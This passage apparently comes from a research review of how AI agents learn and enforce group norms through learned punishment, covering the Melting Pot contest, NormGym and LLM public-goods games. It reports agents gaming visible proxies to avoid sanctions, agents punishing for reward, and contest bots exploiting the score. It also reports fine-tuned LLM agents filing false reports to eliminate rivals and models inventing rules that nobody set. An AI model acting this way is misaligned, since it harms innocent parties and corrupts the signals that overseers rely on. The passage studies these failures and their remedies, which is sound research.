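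| How to change it | Retrain the classifier | Behave differently for long enough | Change the altar and the bounty (untested) | Have the chief announce something else (untested) |
| Depends on one source | No | No | Yes | Yes, but agents can learn to ignore it |
| Provided in advance | Labels for sanctions; a motive to punish | A list of rules; a model of the world; a motive to comply | A visible authority; a matching bounty | A pretrained language model; known candidates for authority |

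The speeds can't be ranked because they measure different things. GPT-4 needed only a few rounds because its training had already covered villages, chiefs and criticism, and the time spent on that training isn't included.

An explicit rule is easy to read, but it describes the group's norm only if the agents use it. A visitor could read the altar correctly and still be wrong about what the agents would do if it changed. The rule learner is more transparent because the probabilities it assigns to the rules on its list determine which ones it follows. But it can't represent a norm that isn't on its list, while a CNM classifier can learn any pattern visible in a single picture.

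Explicit rules can also be hard to revise. After watching agents walk past the apple 100 times, the Bayesian learner in the earlier example would have to see about 150 violations in a row before it stopped obeying the rule. Its method assumes the rules never change, so old evidence counts as much as new. A normative module can adopt a new announcement from a trusted chief immediately, but is slow to change chiefs. If a rival's weight has halved eight times, the old chief has to be wrong eight times before their weights are equal. Both designs would adapt faster if old evidence gradually lost its influence, but a few unusual events could then mislead them more easily.

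Shared authorities work better than a private classifier when sanctions are rare. Sarkar and colleagues object that the CNM relies on public sanctions, which may be hard to observe in reality and so leave too few examples to train a classifier. An agent that knows which chief the group follows can predict criticism of a crop it has never seen anyone criticise. But the whole group depends on the chief, so one mistaken announcement misleads everyone, whereas a CNM agent that misjudges one opportunity to punish adds only one wrong label to a large record.

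### Norms, habits and outside judges

*Reading the Room*, a later study from Gillian Hadfield's group, keeps the idea of a normative module but removes the chiefs. In the study, a small language model joins two others to answer difficult exam questions. The others share their reasoning only if its messages follow a hidden rule, such as replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble".

A newcomer that merely remembered its last ten debates rarely learned the rule, and its accuracy stayed below 30 percent. Modules that edited the newcomer's messages to fit the group helped considerably, but the results depended heavily on the type of rule and the language model the module used.

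The researchers then gave group members personal habits that nobody enforced. Newcomers copied the habits along with the rule, and the newcomers that followed the rule best also copied the most habits. A penalty for copying didn't stop them. When answers were limited to 200 words and the habits were wasteful, such as opening with a sonnet, the strongest model's accuracy and rule-following both fell by more than half.

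Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learners made a similar mistake by inferring rules from things that agents just happened never to do. A CNM classifier is less vulnerable to this because it learns from who gets zapped, so a harmless habit that draws no extra zaps shouldn't look like a norm. In *Reading the Room*, modules that focused on sanctions also copied somewhat fewer habits, but still copied many.

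Telling agents the rules avoids this problem because they don't have to infer them. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) states norms in plain language and lets competing agents report each other. A reported violator can be removed and lose all its later rewards. Someone still has to write the norms and decide which reports are justified.

Hadfield and colleagues have proposed public bodies called Model Specification Institutions, which would maintain standards for the behaviour of AI agents and answer the agents' questions about unclear cases. They would work much like an altar whose content people can update. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists them among the institutions that AI agents may need, but describes it as unclear whether existing institutions will adapt quickly enough to put such designs into practice.

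## Transfer to new partners, places and norms

An agent that has learned to plant red berries and zap free-riders faces different problems with new partners, places and norms. If it joins strangers who also plant red, it has to recognise offences by agents that move and react in ways it has never seen. On an unfamiliar map, it has to find its way around before it can apply any rule. If it joins a group that plants green, its rule is wrong, and it has to work this out from what the others do and whom they zap.

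Vinitsky and colleagues tested the CNM only in groups that had trained together, and only in the games they had trained in. Good results could therefore come from a norm or from agents adapting to each other's habits. If enforcement is a general skill, as the poisonous berry experiment suggests, an agent might chase offenders just as well in a group of strangers, though it would still have to learn what counts as an offence there.

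### Melting Pot's test with strangers

To test agents in Melting Pot, a researcher trains a "focal population" on one of the games, by any method and for as long as they like. The test then mixes some of these agents with a "background population" of bots that trained separately. The map and rules stay the same, so only the partners are new.

Leibo and colleagues keep an agent's network fixed during the test, although an agent with a memory can still respond to what it saw earlier in the episode. The agent's score is the average reward of the focal agents alone.

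Agapiou and colleagues distinguish two test modes. Resident mode, in which the focal agents outnumber the bots, tests whether the agents keep cooperating when a few strangers are present. Visitor mode, in which the bots are the majority, often tests whether a visitor can pick up the local norms and follow them. A group whose members apply one stable norm everywhere can do well as residents and badly as visitors.

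The bots are less like members of a foreign society than these descriptions suggest. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Melting Pot Contest* that designers decide how a bot should behave and then reward it for particular events, such as cleaning. For more complex behaviour, designers write a short script that switches between several trained behaviours. A population plants green, for example, because a designer chose that behaviour. An agent that copes with such bots might still struggle with a group whose norm developed from its own history of zaps, where enforcement is likely to be less consistent.

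### Partners who punish, and partners who free-ride

Trivedi and colleagues list 22 test scenarios from four Melting Pot games. The main types are these:

| Game | Focal agents visit | Focal agents host |
|---|---|---|
| Allelopathic Harvest | Groups that plant green, or groups that plant red | Bots that plant red or green |
| Clean Up | Altruists, groups that take turns, or reciprocators | Free-riders, or one or two reciprocators |
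| Prisoner's Dilemma | Bots that always cooperate, or bots that defect forever after one to three defections | Bots that always cooperate, or bots that always defect |
| Territory | Aggressors, or bots that do nothing | An aggressor, or a bot that does nothing |

Free-riding bots are the obvious targets for punishment in Clean Up, but they don't learn during the test, so zapping one can stop it from free-riding only if it already responds to hits. Zapping can still raise the score by removing a competitor for the apples, as in commons harvest, so a high score in this scenario doesn't show that the focal agents enforce a norm.

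The reciprocators clean when others clean and stop when others stop, so they punish without using the beam. The scenarios include both "nice" reciprocators, which start by cooperating, and "suspicious" ones, which wait for others to cooperate first. The unforgiving bots in the Prisoner's Dilemma retaliate by defecting for the rest of the episode, so a visitor that defects once to see what happens may get no more cooperation from them. A CNM agent would not record either kind of retaliation as disapproval because it counts only zaps.

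The two visits in Allelopathic Harvest test more directly whether an agent can adopt a local norm, but only if researchers examine their results separately. An agent that always plants red conforms in one visit and violates the norm in the other, so its average could match that of an agent that identifies the local norm correctly half the time.

### The 2023 contest

More than 600 people in over 100 teams entered the contest. During development, 73 teams tested their agents on the 22 public scenarios, whose code they could inspect. The organisers then created 51 hidden scenarios and let teams practise on 12 of them for ten days, with scores as the only feedback. For the final ranking, 23 teams each chose up to three of their earlier entries, and the organisers ran each entry for 80 episodes per scenario.

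Trivedi and colleagues scaled the scores so that anything above 1 beat the best published baseline, and eight of the 23 teams scored above 1. Several of those eight used reinforcement learning, so trained agents improved on the earlier results. However, the hidden scenarios were more similar to the public ones than the organisers had expected, which made the test of generalisation easier than intended.

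The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes the rules of the winning entry, which its designers wrote by hand, without any learning. In Allelopathic Harvest, each agent walked to the nearest ripe berry. If none was ripe, it recoloured the nearest berry that wasn't red. It zapped any green player that came within range on the way. The team also submitted a version that preferred green. Each version had a fixed favourite colour and didn't need information about what the local group approved of.

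In Clean Up, the team's agents lined up along the west wall. At step 35, the two nearest the water became cleaners and the others went to harvest apples. One cleaner left for the orchard after seeing two other players in the water, and the other after seeing three. This divides the work sensibly, but it also lets the team free-ride on strangers who are willing to clean.

Much of the winners' advantage came from telling teammates and strangers apart. In the territory game, their agents began with a fixed sequence of turns and shots, and treated any neighbour that didn't perform it as a stranger. In one recorded episode, two focal agents killed the only background agent and then divided the territory between themselves.

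Another of the top six teams, which trained its agents, tried something similar with colour. In Allelopathic Harvest, its agents were supposed to turn blue once the field was uniform, so that they could recognise each other. The team had confused the codes for red and blue, noticed on the last day, and did poorly in this game. The CNM relies on the same colours to show who has been working. If agents can also use them to recognise each other, punishment based on colour may target outsiders instead of free-riders.

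The contest's score encouraged such tricks because it ignored what happened to the bots. Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high scores often left the bots badly off, and that the problem was worst for hand-written rules. The top two teams also did very well in some games and very badly in others. A high overall score therefore doesn't show that agents can cooperate with strangers in general, or that they have learned to enforce a norm among them.

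### Learning an arbitrary rule in 200 steps

Melting Pot varies the partners but uses few norms, and most of them are easy to guess from the game. *NormGym* has 50 hidden norms that its designers deliberately made arbitrary, so that a language model can't rely on what it already knows about polite behaviour. They belong to four families:

| Family | Number of norms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Everyone must leave through the left door |
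| Procedure | 11 | Agents may move only on even-numbered turns |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue at the counter must form a zigzag |
| Allocation | 11 | Agents in orange shirts must sit at the top left |

A newcomer joins five to nine scripted agents in a simulated café. It has to reach a counter, a seat or some other place, and then leave. It earns 10 points for each goal, and loses 0.1 per step, 5 for causing a collision and 20 for breaking the norm. A single violation therefore cancels the reward for both goals. The environment detects every violation and marks the offender with a red X that everyone can see.

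The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm. At each step, a language model sees the scene, chooses a move, and writes down its current guess about the norm and how confident it is. At least one of the scripted agents ignores the norm, so there are usually sanctions to watch.

The model then uses its final guess in six new episodes and can't revise it. Three take place in the same café with new starting positions and goals, and three in another setting, such as a bank or a library. In each episode, the shortest route breaks the norm, so the newcomer can't comply by luck while heading straight for its goals. It achieves "joint success" if it completes both goals without violating the norm.

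The newcomer never punishes anyone, because it can only move in four directions or wait, and the environment issues all the sanctions. *NormGym* therefore measures whether an agent can learn to comply. A model that does well could still punish the wrong agents, or none, if it were able to punish.

### How much carries over to a new place

The designers tested seven language models and two networks that learned by trial and error with a standard algorithm called DQN. These are the main results, in percent:

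| Newcomer | Joint success, same layout | Joint success, new layout | Task success, same layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3 | 51.3 | 95.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0 | 40.7 | 86.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0 | 16.7 | 90.3 |
| Better DQN network | 12.7 | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7 | 88.7 | 99.7 |
| Best human attempt per norm | 88.0 | 88.0 | 100.0 |

The four smaller language models stayed below 5 percent joint success on both layouts.

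Moving to a new layout made little difference to the two strongest models. Opus 5 succeeded in 83 of 150 episodes in the café and 77 of 150 elsewhere, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A rule written in words, such as "leave through the left door", means the same in a library as in a café. Results varied more between types of norm. In the café, Opus 5's success rate was 69.4 percent for access norms but only 30.3 percent for allocation norms, which often require an agent to track other agents' groups or which seats are taken.

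GPT-5.6 Sol had much more trouble finding out the norm than following it. When the designers told it the norm, its success in the café rose from 44.0 to 90.7 percent.

The human figure of 88.0 percent counts only the best attempt at each norm, not the average. Fifty people each attempted two of the 25 norms, which makes about four attempts per norm. If every attempt had a 40 percent chance of success, at least one of the four would succeed 87 percent of the time. The typical participant may therefore have done no better than Opus 5. The designers used the figure only to confirm that people can solve the tasks.

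Much of the DQN network's drop from 12.7 to 2.0 percent comes from a failure to navigate new layouts rather than a failure to transfer the norm. When the designers removed the penalties for violations and collisions, the same type of network completed 98.3 percent of its goals in the café but only 34.3 percent on new layouts. If an agent can't find the exit, its results don't show whether it has learned which exit is allowed.

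The penalties discouraged violations mainly by teaching both DQN networks to stand still most of the time. The networks waited on about 55 percent of steps, and in about a fifth of episodes they did nothing else. An extra reward for moving closer to the goal raised the better network's task success from 16.0 to 54.7 percent but lowered its joint success to 7.3 percent.

Other trial-and-error learners have acquired arbitrary norms with more training. Köster and colleagues' agents learned to avoid a harmless taboo berry, but they trained for a billion steps, compared with a million for the DQN networks. The DQN networks also started from scratch for every norm, so *NormGym* tests whether they can apply a norm in a new place, but not whether learning one norm helps them learn another.

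### Punished oneself, or watching others

The designers also tracked the models' written guesses over the 200 steps, and GPT-5.6 Sol rated how closely each guess matched the real norm. Thirty people checked a sample of the ratings and agreed with about 70 percent of them. The stronger models' guesses improved quickly during the first 50 steps and hardly improved after that, although the models kept breaking the norm and receiving sanctions.

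The models' guesses about the norm improved most after they had broken it themselves, less after another agent had, and barely at all after others had complied. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that agents had to stay six cells away from members of other groups. Over the next 56 steps, the other agents made 173 moves that contradicted this, and none drew a sanction. The model revised its guess only when it was sanctioned itself. By contrast, most human participants reported learning either from others or equally from others and their own mistakes.

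Part of this asymmetry may come from how the test presents the evidence. According to the appendix, the prompt describes sanctions against the model in words, while sanctions against others appear as marks in the picture. The model's memory covers the last ten steps, plus up to five older steps on which it broke the norm itself. Another agent's violation drops out after ten steps unless the model has mentioned it in its written guess. The main text describes a fuller record of everyone's sanctions, so it isn't entirely clear what the models could read. Describing both kinds of sanction in the same way and keeping them in memory under the same rules would show how much of the asymmetry remains.

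Ignoring compliance is a different kind of mistake. One agent walking past a forbidden seat is only weak evidence of a rule, as the experiments with Bayesian rule learners showed, but 173 unpunished moves should be enough to reject a rule that forbids them. CNM classifiers can use this evidence because the public record includes all the opportunities to punish that no agent took.

The models also invented rules. Of the separate rules in Opus 5's final guesses, 43 percent had no basis in the norm, and another 29 percent only repeated the task instructions. For one queueing norm, Opus 5 described the queue correctly but added a compulsory exit route and several areas that nobody could enter. A newcomer that follows such extra rules takes a longer route at worst. If it could also punish, it might enforce them against agents that had done nothing wrong.

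Simple imitation doesn't seem to explain the successes. The designers took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved perfectly and gave all the background agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still succeeded every time on six of the eight. On one of the other two, it treated the pauses as evidence of a rule about queueing and right of way, and missed the forbidden door.

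### Training for norms in general

Could a model learn to pick up new norms by practising on others? The designers fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the remaining 17. They trained separately within each family, so a model that had practised with a forbidden left door might face a forbidden right door in the test. They compared four types of practice:

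| Practice | Accuracy on the practised skill, before and after | Joint success on new norms |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.0 |
| Picking the norm from a list | 16.6 → 47.0 | 3.9 |
| Choosing a permitted move | 26.0 → 55.7 | 2.0 |
| Judging another agent's move | 53.4 → 79.9 | 0.0 |
| Choosing and judging together | 39.7 → 70.2 | 13.7 |

Each joint success rate comes from 51 episodes, so the best result, 13.7 percent, is seven successes, compared with none before training. The improvement is real but small, and the model still learned almost nothing from sanctions against others.

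Judging others is the closest that *NormGym* comes to enforcement. The model that practised only judging became fairly good at recognising others' violations, including violations of norms it hadn't practised, but it never completed a test episode without violating a norm itself. This fits the finding from the berry game that agents learn to enforce and to comply separately. The comparison with models that practised choosing moves isn't entirely fair, though, because those models had first trained on successful episodes and the judging-only model had not.

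### Language models that pay to punish

Evidence about enforcement by language models comes from simpler games. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents played 15 rounds of a pot game. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute. The game multiplied contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally. Before contributing, each agent chose between a group with sanctions and one without. Members of the group with sanctions got 20 more tokens, which they could keep or spend on rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent either gave the recipient one token or took away three.

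Punishing rarely benefits the punisher in this game. With all seven agents in one group, each extra token an agent contributes returns only 0.23 tokens to every member, so a punishment token has to bring in more than four extra tokens before the punisher recovers it. The simulation also gave agents new labels every round, so a punisher couldn't check whether its target had improved.

The human figures below come from a 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues, on which the game is based:

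| Players | Average contribution | Choices of the group with sanctions, percent | Punishments per reward | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 18.3 | 92.9 | 1.66 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.71 | 99.62 | 0.06 | 46.83 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.34 | 98.48 | 0.05 | 45.71 |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 97.52 | 0.00 | 48.07 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.07 | 100.00 | 0.71 | 41.47 |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 28.00 | 0.60 | 39.83 |

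Llama matched the human contributions with almost no punishment, giving about 17 rewards for every punishment. GPT-4o contributed less but earned slightly more, perhaps because Llama lost tokens to punishment. If everyone joins the group with sanctions, an average contribution of *c* tokens should give each agent 40 + 0.6*c* tokens before any punishment. GPT-4o earned almost exactly the 48.2 tokens this predicts, while Llama earned 4.4 less than the predicted 51.2. Rewards only move tokens between agents, but each punishment token destroys four, so a little over one punishment token per agent and round would account for Llama's loss. As with Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents, the group that cooperated the most didn't earn the most, although Llama's payoffs varied a lot between runs.

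The o1 and o3-mini models, which reason at length before answering, punished more and contributed less. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to cooperation. All of these models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their ranking may not apply to current ones. The study also doesn't show that punishment caused the low contributions, since low contributions may have led agents to punish more.

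The punishment stage in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* did not raise contributions at any model size. The 32-billion-parameter model mostly punished low contributors, but choosing the right targets isn't enough if they don't change their behaviour.

Language models bring habits from human writing into these games, but those habits evidently don't make them reliable enforcers. Some models barely punish, and others punish without much effect. The games also make the group's needs obvious, because every agent can see how much the others contributed. None of these experiments tests whether an agent can first infer an unfamiliar norm, as in *NormGym*, and then enforce it against the right agents.

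### When groups with different norms meet

Vinitsky and colleagues didn't test what would happen if 12 CNM agents from a group that plants red joined four from a group that plants green, but their design allows some predictions. Planting green would be about three times as risky as planting red, because green planters would have 12 potential punishers rather than four. If the agents' policies keep training while their classifiers stay frozen, the minority should gradually switch to red. But its classifiers would still label red planting as disapproved, so its agents would still get 0.2 points for every zap at a red planter. The minority could therefore end up planting red while punishing others for doing the same.

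With eight agents from each group, neither colour would be safer, and the two groups could keep punishing each other. An agent that is hit a second time loses 10 points, as much as a punisher earns in pseudo-reward from 50 supported zaps.

If one group were larger, classifiers that kept learning from a shared record would probably lead the two groups to agree sooner. Green planters would be zapped more than average, so all the classifiers, including the minority's, would begin to flag green. Freezing the classifiers protects a norm from collapse within one group, but it also prevents two groups from agreeing on a common norm.

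Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, studied such meetings between pairs of agents. They were concerned that systems trained separately by different companies and then released into the same world may both be disposed to cooperate but follow different standards of fairness.

In an invented example, two players each choose between two concerts. If both go to hear Bach, they get 4 and 1 points. If both go to hear Stravinsky, they get 2 each, and if they split up, they get nothing. If one player maximizes the total and the other aims for equality, the first goes to Bach and the second to Stravinsky, so both get nothing even though neither is selfish.

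Stastny and colleagues used an algorithm that learns a policy for cooperating and a policy for punishing, and switches to punishing when the partner seems to defect. The designer chooses the standard of fairness that defines cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, where there is one obvious way to cooperate, agents usually cooperated even if they had trained separately. In two games where the players could disagree about fairness, separately trained agents with the same standard did slightly worse than agents trained together, and those with different standards did much worse.

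In one of these games, a version of the Coin Game, some agents also misclassified the disagreement as cheating. Players can collect one type of coin only by acting together, which gives the highest total reward but benefits one player more. If the goal is equality, the disadvantaged player should therefore take an extra coin now and then. Agents whose only goal was a high total reward treated some of these moves as defection and punished them. Punishment that deters cheating within a group can thus worsen a disagreement between groups.

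As a remedy, the researchers give each agent a set of acceptable standards. Before punishing, the agent checks whether its partner's behaviour fits another standard in the set. If it does, the agent picks a standard from the set again at random. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the standards. In the experiments, pairs failed to coordinate only when their sets had no standard in common.

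A CNM agent can't make this check. Its classifier only outputs flagged or not flagged, and doesn't distinguish an agent that follows no rule from one that follows another group's rule. A designer could perhaps give the agent one classifier for each group it has known and let it punish only what all of them flag. It would then tolerate both red and green planters and still zap free-riders.

Stastny and colleagues' method requires each agent to know the other's rewards, which CNM agents keep private. Even with that information, an agent that accepts both standards will end up following its partner's preference whenever the partner accepts only its own standard.

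## Ways the learned punishment can be exploited

An agent can gain by interfering with the CNM at almost any point, from the colours that show agents' work to the pseudo-reward for punishing. Vinitsky and colleagues saw their agents manipulate the colours. Other weaknesses have only been seen in related systems or inferred from the design.

### Looking busy

While developing Allelopathic Harvest, Vinitsky and colleagues saw agents rapidly recolour berries to avoid looking like free-riders. Planting colours an agent only if it changes a berry's colour, so agents that turned grey after eating in a nearly uniform field had few chances to regain their colour.

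In an entirely red field, an agent can turn red only if someone first plants another colour. To stay red, agents therefore need a supply of berries in other colours, and each of these slightly slows the field's growth until someone replants it red. This cycle of replanting looks productive but doesn't improve the harvest.

Colour had been a good proxy for work because agents could get it only by planting, and planting usually helped the field. Once punishment depended on colour, agents had a reason to want the colour itself, and in a uniform field that was almost the only reason left to plant. A measure becomes less reliable when people can gain by scoring well on it, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. The agents seem to have been protecting themselves from unfair punishment, but a real free-rider could avoid deserved punishment in the same way.

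Vinitsky and colleagues' remedy was to make agents turn grey less often as the field becomes more uniform. This also makes free-riders harder to spot. An agent that has just planted can eat this many berries on average before it turns grey:

| Share of the most common colour | Berries eaten, including the one that turns the agent grey |
|---|---|
| 33 percent | 1.5 |
| 70 percent | 3.3 |
| 90 percent | 10 |
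| 98 percent | 50 |

In Clean Up with Startup Problem, an agent that cleans one patch of pollution after every twentieth apple never turns grey. A classifier given a single picture can't distinguish this agent from one that cleans constantly.

The short video clips that Vinitsky and colleagues suggest could show some of what an agent did before it met the punisher, but the classifier would have to learn the relevant pattern from far more data with no more zaps to learn from. Cars that shared such clips would also reveal more about their passengers and surroundings. A 20-step clip would still miss most of the difference between an agent that works every 30 steps and one that works every 300.

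A zap also leaves a mark on its target for up to 50 steps, which the classifier can see. If agents often zap marked targets again, the classifier could learn that marked agents deserve punishment, whatever they did. Any agent could then get the group to punish an innocent neighbour by zapping it once. Vinitsky and colleagues don't report whether their classifiers used the mark. Hiding the mark from the classifier would remove this risk, but would also prevent the classifier from learning to spare offenders that have already been punished.

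### Insincere zaps in the public record

The record counts every zap as disapproval, so an agent can influence everyone's classifier by zapping neighbours whose behaviour it doesn't mind. Vinitsky and colleagues did not test this, but their balanced loss suggests that it might take only a few false labels.

Take the earlier invented example, in which half of 1,000 opportunities involve grey agents and half involve coloured ones. With the balanced loss, an ideal classifier flags whichever colour agents zap more often. The table shows how many false zaps at coloured agents would reverse its judgement, first while the group has only a slight tendency to punish free-riders and then after that tendency has become a norm:

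| | Slight tendency | Established norm |
|---|---|---|
| Grey agents zapped | 40 of 500 | 200 of 500 |
| Coloured agents zapped | 15 of 500 | 5 of 500 |
| False zaps needed | 26 | 196 |
| Insincere agents needed, out of 16 | 1 | 7 |

The last row assumes that each agent gets an equal share of the opportunities, about 31 of them with coloured targets, and that insincere agents zap at every opportunity with a coloured target. If they also spared all grey agents, five insincere agents would be enough to reverse the established norm.

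One agent out of sixteen could therefore decide what the group condemns, provided it acts early. The balanced loss lets a group build a norm from a small difference in zap rates, even if one agent created that difference on purpose. After the reversal, the honest agents earn pseudo-reward for zapping coloured agents, and their zaps keep the false norm going. Real classifiers will follow this arithmetic only roughly.

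The environment also takes no points from an agent that fires an insincere zap. A CNM agent loses pseudo-reward for going against its classifier, but an agent built without the pseudo-reward loses only the time. Freezing the classifiers keeps later insincere zaps from misleading them, but preserves the effect of earlier ones. Checking the classifiers' accuracy wouldn't reveal that they had been misled, because they would correctly predict whom the misled group zaps.

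*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* provides experimental evidence from a related system, in which language models report each other's violations. The models play one of three games, in which they compete for votes on social media, compete for users as chatbots, or fish in a shared lake. In the simplest version, any report removes its target from the game. Half of the agents are "bad". In one set of experiments, the researchers had fine-tuned the bad agents on bad advice and insecure code, which were unrelated to reporting or to the games.

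These agents still used false reports to eliminate competitors. In the social media and chatbot games, good agents were eliminated nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishing game, the same kind of agent mostly filed accurate reports, probably because anyone who overfishes reduces everyone's catch. False reporting thus seems to depend on whether an agent benefits from eliminating any rival or only rivals that break the norm. When the researchers instead told the bad agents to win at all costs, those agents filed so many false reports in the fishing game that most agents were eliminated within three rounds.

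The researchers then compared several remedies. They scored each by how much better it separated violators from compliant agents than random removal, which scores 1. These are the results with the fine-tuned bad agents:

| Response to reports | Social media | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check each report with a small language model | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
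| Check, and remove reporters whose reports fail | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Weight reports by the reporter's reputation | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| The same, with growing penalties for false reports | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Checking every report takes computation, and a false reporter can try again. Removing reporters whose reports fail the check deters abuse, but it also removes honest agents that make a mistake. With the chatbots, removing reporters this way did worse than chance.

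Reputation distinguishes occasional mistakes from habitual abuse. If the checker has upheld *v* of an agent's reports and rejected *f*, the agent's reputation is

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*).

An agent that alternates true and false reports keeps a reputation of about 0.5 indefinitely. To prevent this, the last method in the table makes each false report count for more than the one before. If the *j*-th false report counts as 3*j*, for example, the agent's reputation falls to 0.16 after four reports of each kind and to 0.03 after twenty. Its reports then trigger a check only if enough other agents report the same target. This method came first or second in eleven of the twelve combinations of game and type of bad agent.

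These remedies need a checker with a standard for what counts as a violation. The CNM has no such standard, since the group's zaps define a violation. The record identifies each punisher, so designers could instead give less weight to agents whose zaps disagree with everyone else's. But this would also reduce the influence of the first agent to punish a harmful practice, making bad norms harder to change.

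### New offences after the freeze

A frozen classifier can't learn to classify a new kind of defection as wrong. This is a fairly direct inference from the design. Suppose that after the freeze, three red agents learn to surround a patch of ripe berries and keep the others out. A single picture is enough to show what they are doing, but the classifier was trained when red agents were hard-working planters. If it classifies their behaviour as acceptable, any agent that zaps them loses pseudo-reward. This discourages agents from punishing the blockers, even if they have learned from losing food that the blockers are harmful.

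Some evidence suggests that this is not always a problem. In Allelopathic Harvest, agents kept learning for hundreds of millions of steps after the freeze, which gave them plenty of time to find loopholes, yet most groups planted as before. However, the game offers few ways to defect, and measuring planting wouldn't show whether some agents had found a way to take more than their share of the berries.

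Groups that let the classifier keep learning lost most of their early gains. A compromise would be to retrain it briefly from time to time on a mixture of old and new entries. New offences would then go unpunished until the next update, and each update would give insincere agents another chance to influence the classifier. Retraining also can't help with offences that look like good conduct in a single picture, such as cleaning once for every 20 apples.

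Tang and colleagues' APC has the same weakness, because its frozen detector knows only the harm that was possible during its training.

### Punishing for the reward

An agent gets the pseudo-reward for a supported zap whether or not anyone behaves better afterwards, so punishing can become worthwhile for the pseudo-reward alone. This has also happened in related systems, such as the two CNM agents that came to punish everything in the Coin Game.

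The original CNM games contain a milder version of the same incentive, although its effects are inferred. An agent gets the same pseudo-reward for a first hit as for the second, which is much more harmful. If the classifier still flags the frozen target, an agent in Clean Up with Startup Problem can earn the equivalent of another apple by inflicting a loss of ten. The second hit should also be easier than the first because the target can't run away. CNM groups still earned more than ordinary learners even with such losses counted, so any excess punishment did not cancel the gains from cooperation.

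Designers could reward agents only for the first hit. That would remove the incentive for excess punishment, but also most of the deterrent. In an evenly mixed berry field, an agent loses only about 0.2 points during a 25-step freeze, so it might accept one occasionally.

Designers could also reduce the pseudo-reward. Even the smallest value that Vinitsky and colleagues tried in Allelopathic Harvest equalled the reward from several steps of eating, so there is probably room to lower it, but below some level agents would stop chasing offenders and go back to eating.

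Rewards for punishment also give punishers a reason to want offending to continue. In the berry game by Köster and colleagues, punishers stop earning bounties once everyone obeys the taboo. But two agents can't profit by taking turns as offender and punisher, because each hit leaves the pair 20 points worse off. In the CNM, however, a first hit takes no points from the target, so two agents whose colours the classifier flags could both earn pseudo-reward by zapping each other, and would lose only the time they spend frozen.

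This loophole would close if every hit reduced the pair's combined reward. But heavier penalties also make mistakes more harmful, and deducting reward directly from the punisher would bring back the second-order free-rider problem.

### Agents that never punish

Vinitsky and colleagues did not mix CNM agents with agents that lack the built-in motive to punish, so any claim about how a mixed group would behave is an inference.

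In Allelopathic Harvest, an agent would gain little by not punishing. If approaching and zapping an offender takes five steps, an agent that keeps eating instead gains about 0.04 to 0.2 points, depending on the field. A company might have better reasons to leave out the motive to punish, for example because a car that honks at others annoys its passengers.

Agents that never zap would do little damage to the classifiers, much less than insincere punishers. If half of the agents never zap and meet the same mix of targets as the others, the zap rate halves in every situation, and so does the average, so an ideal balanced classifier still flags the same situations. With the ordinary loss, a situation in which 60 percent of opportunities ended in a zap would drop to 30 percent and no longer be flagged.

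Deterrence would suffer more, because an offender loses 10 points only if it is hit twice in quick succession. With half as many punishers, it gets hit about half as often. The chance of the heavy penalty falls to about a quarter of its previous level if the two hits usually come from different agents and are fairly rare, but only halves if one agent usually delivers both.

Tang and colleagues ran the closest test with other types of agent. They placed an APC agent among ordinary learners and among agents with fixed behaviour, in the pot game and the Stag Hunt. The ordinary learners shifted towards cooperation, and the APC agent then punished less. This suggests that punishment can influence agents that don't share the punisher's design. But Tang and colleagues measured how often the APC agent punished, and did not report whether the ordinary learners earned more than it did. If they did,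 a designer would still have reason to build an agent that doesn't punish.

One proposed remedy is to punish agents that fail to punish. Dasgupta and Musolesi point out that this can continue without end, because someone also has to punish those who don't punish the non-punishers. They describe how to avoid this by having everyone pay into a fund for fines before the game begins. Anyone who doesn't pay is easy to identify, even if nobody has defected yet. However, the fund is a step towards central authority, which decentralised punishment was supposed to make unnecessary.

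The CNM's record includes opportunities to punish that agents did not take, so it could reveal non-punishers without such a fund. If other agents zap free-riders 40 percent of the time, an agent that behaved like them would pass up ten independent opportunities in a row only about 0.6 percent of the time. But the classifier uses images and not agents' identities, so agents would need another way to assess each other's histories. An agent that rarely punishes could also pass the test with a few token zaps.

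Punishing non-punishers works only if the penalties are large enough. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), language models reliably punished the defectors and non-punishers that their assigned strategies required them to punish. When the models chose the size of the penalties, defectors still took over, in one experiment by the second iteration. The models apparently chose penalties too small to make defection unprofitable.

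### Retaliation and punishment of cooperators

Antisocial punishment, which means punishing people who cooperate, is common among humans. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) summarises public goods experiments with sixteen groups of participants, where antisocial punishment was widespread. In some groups it was strong enough to cancel punishment's benefit to cooperation. It was harsher in places with weaker norms of civic cooperation and a weaker rule of law.

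Mathematical models give similar results. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) reviews a pot game in which players can decline to take part. When the model allows antisocial punishment, cooperation is about as likely to emerge as it is without punishment. Most antisocial punishers in this game are players who stay out and punish the contributors, which keeps cooperators from displacing them.

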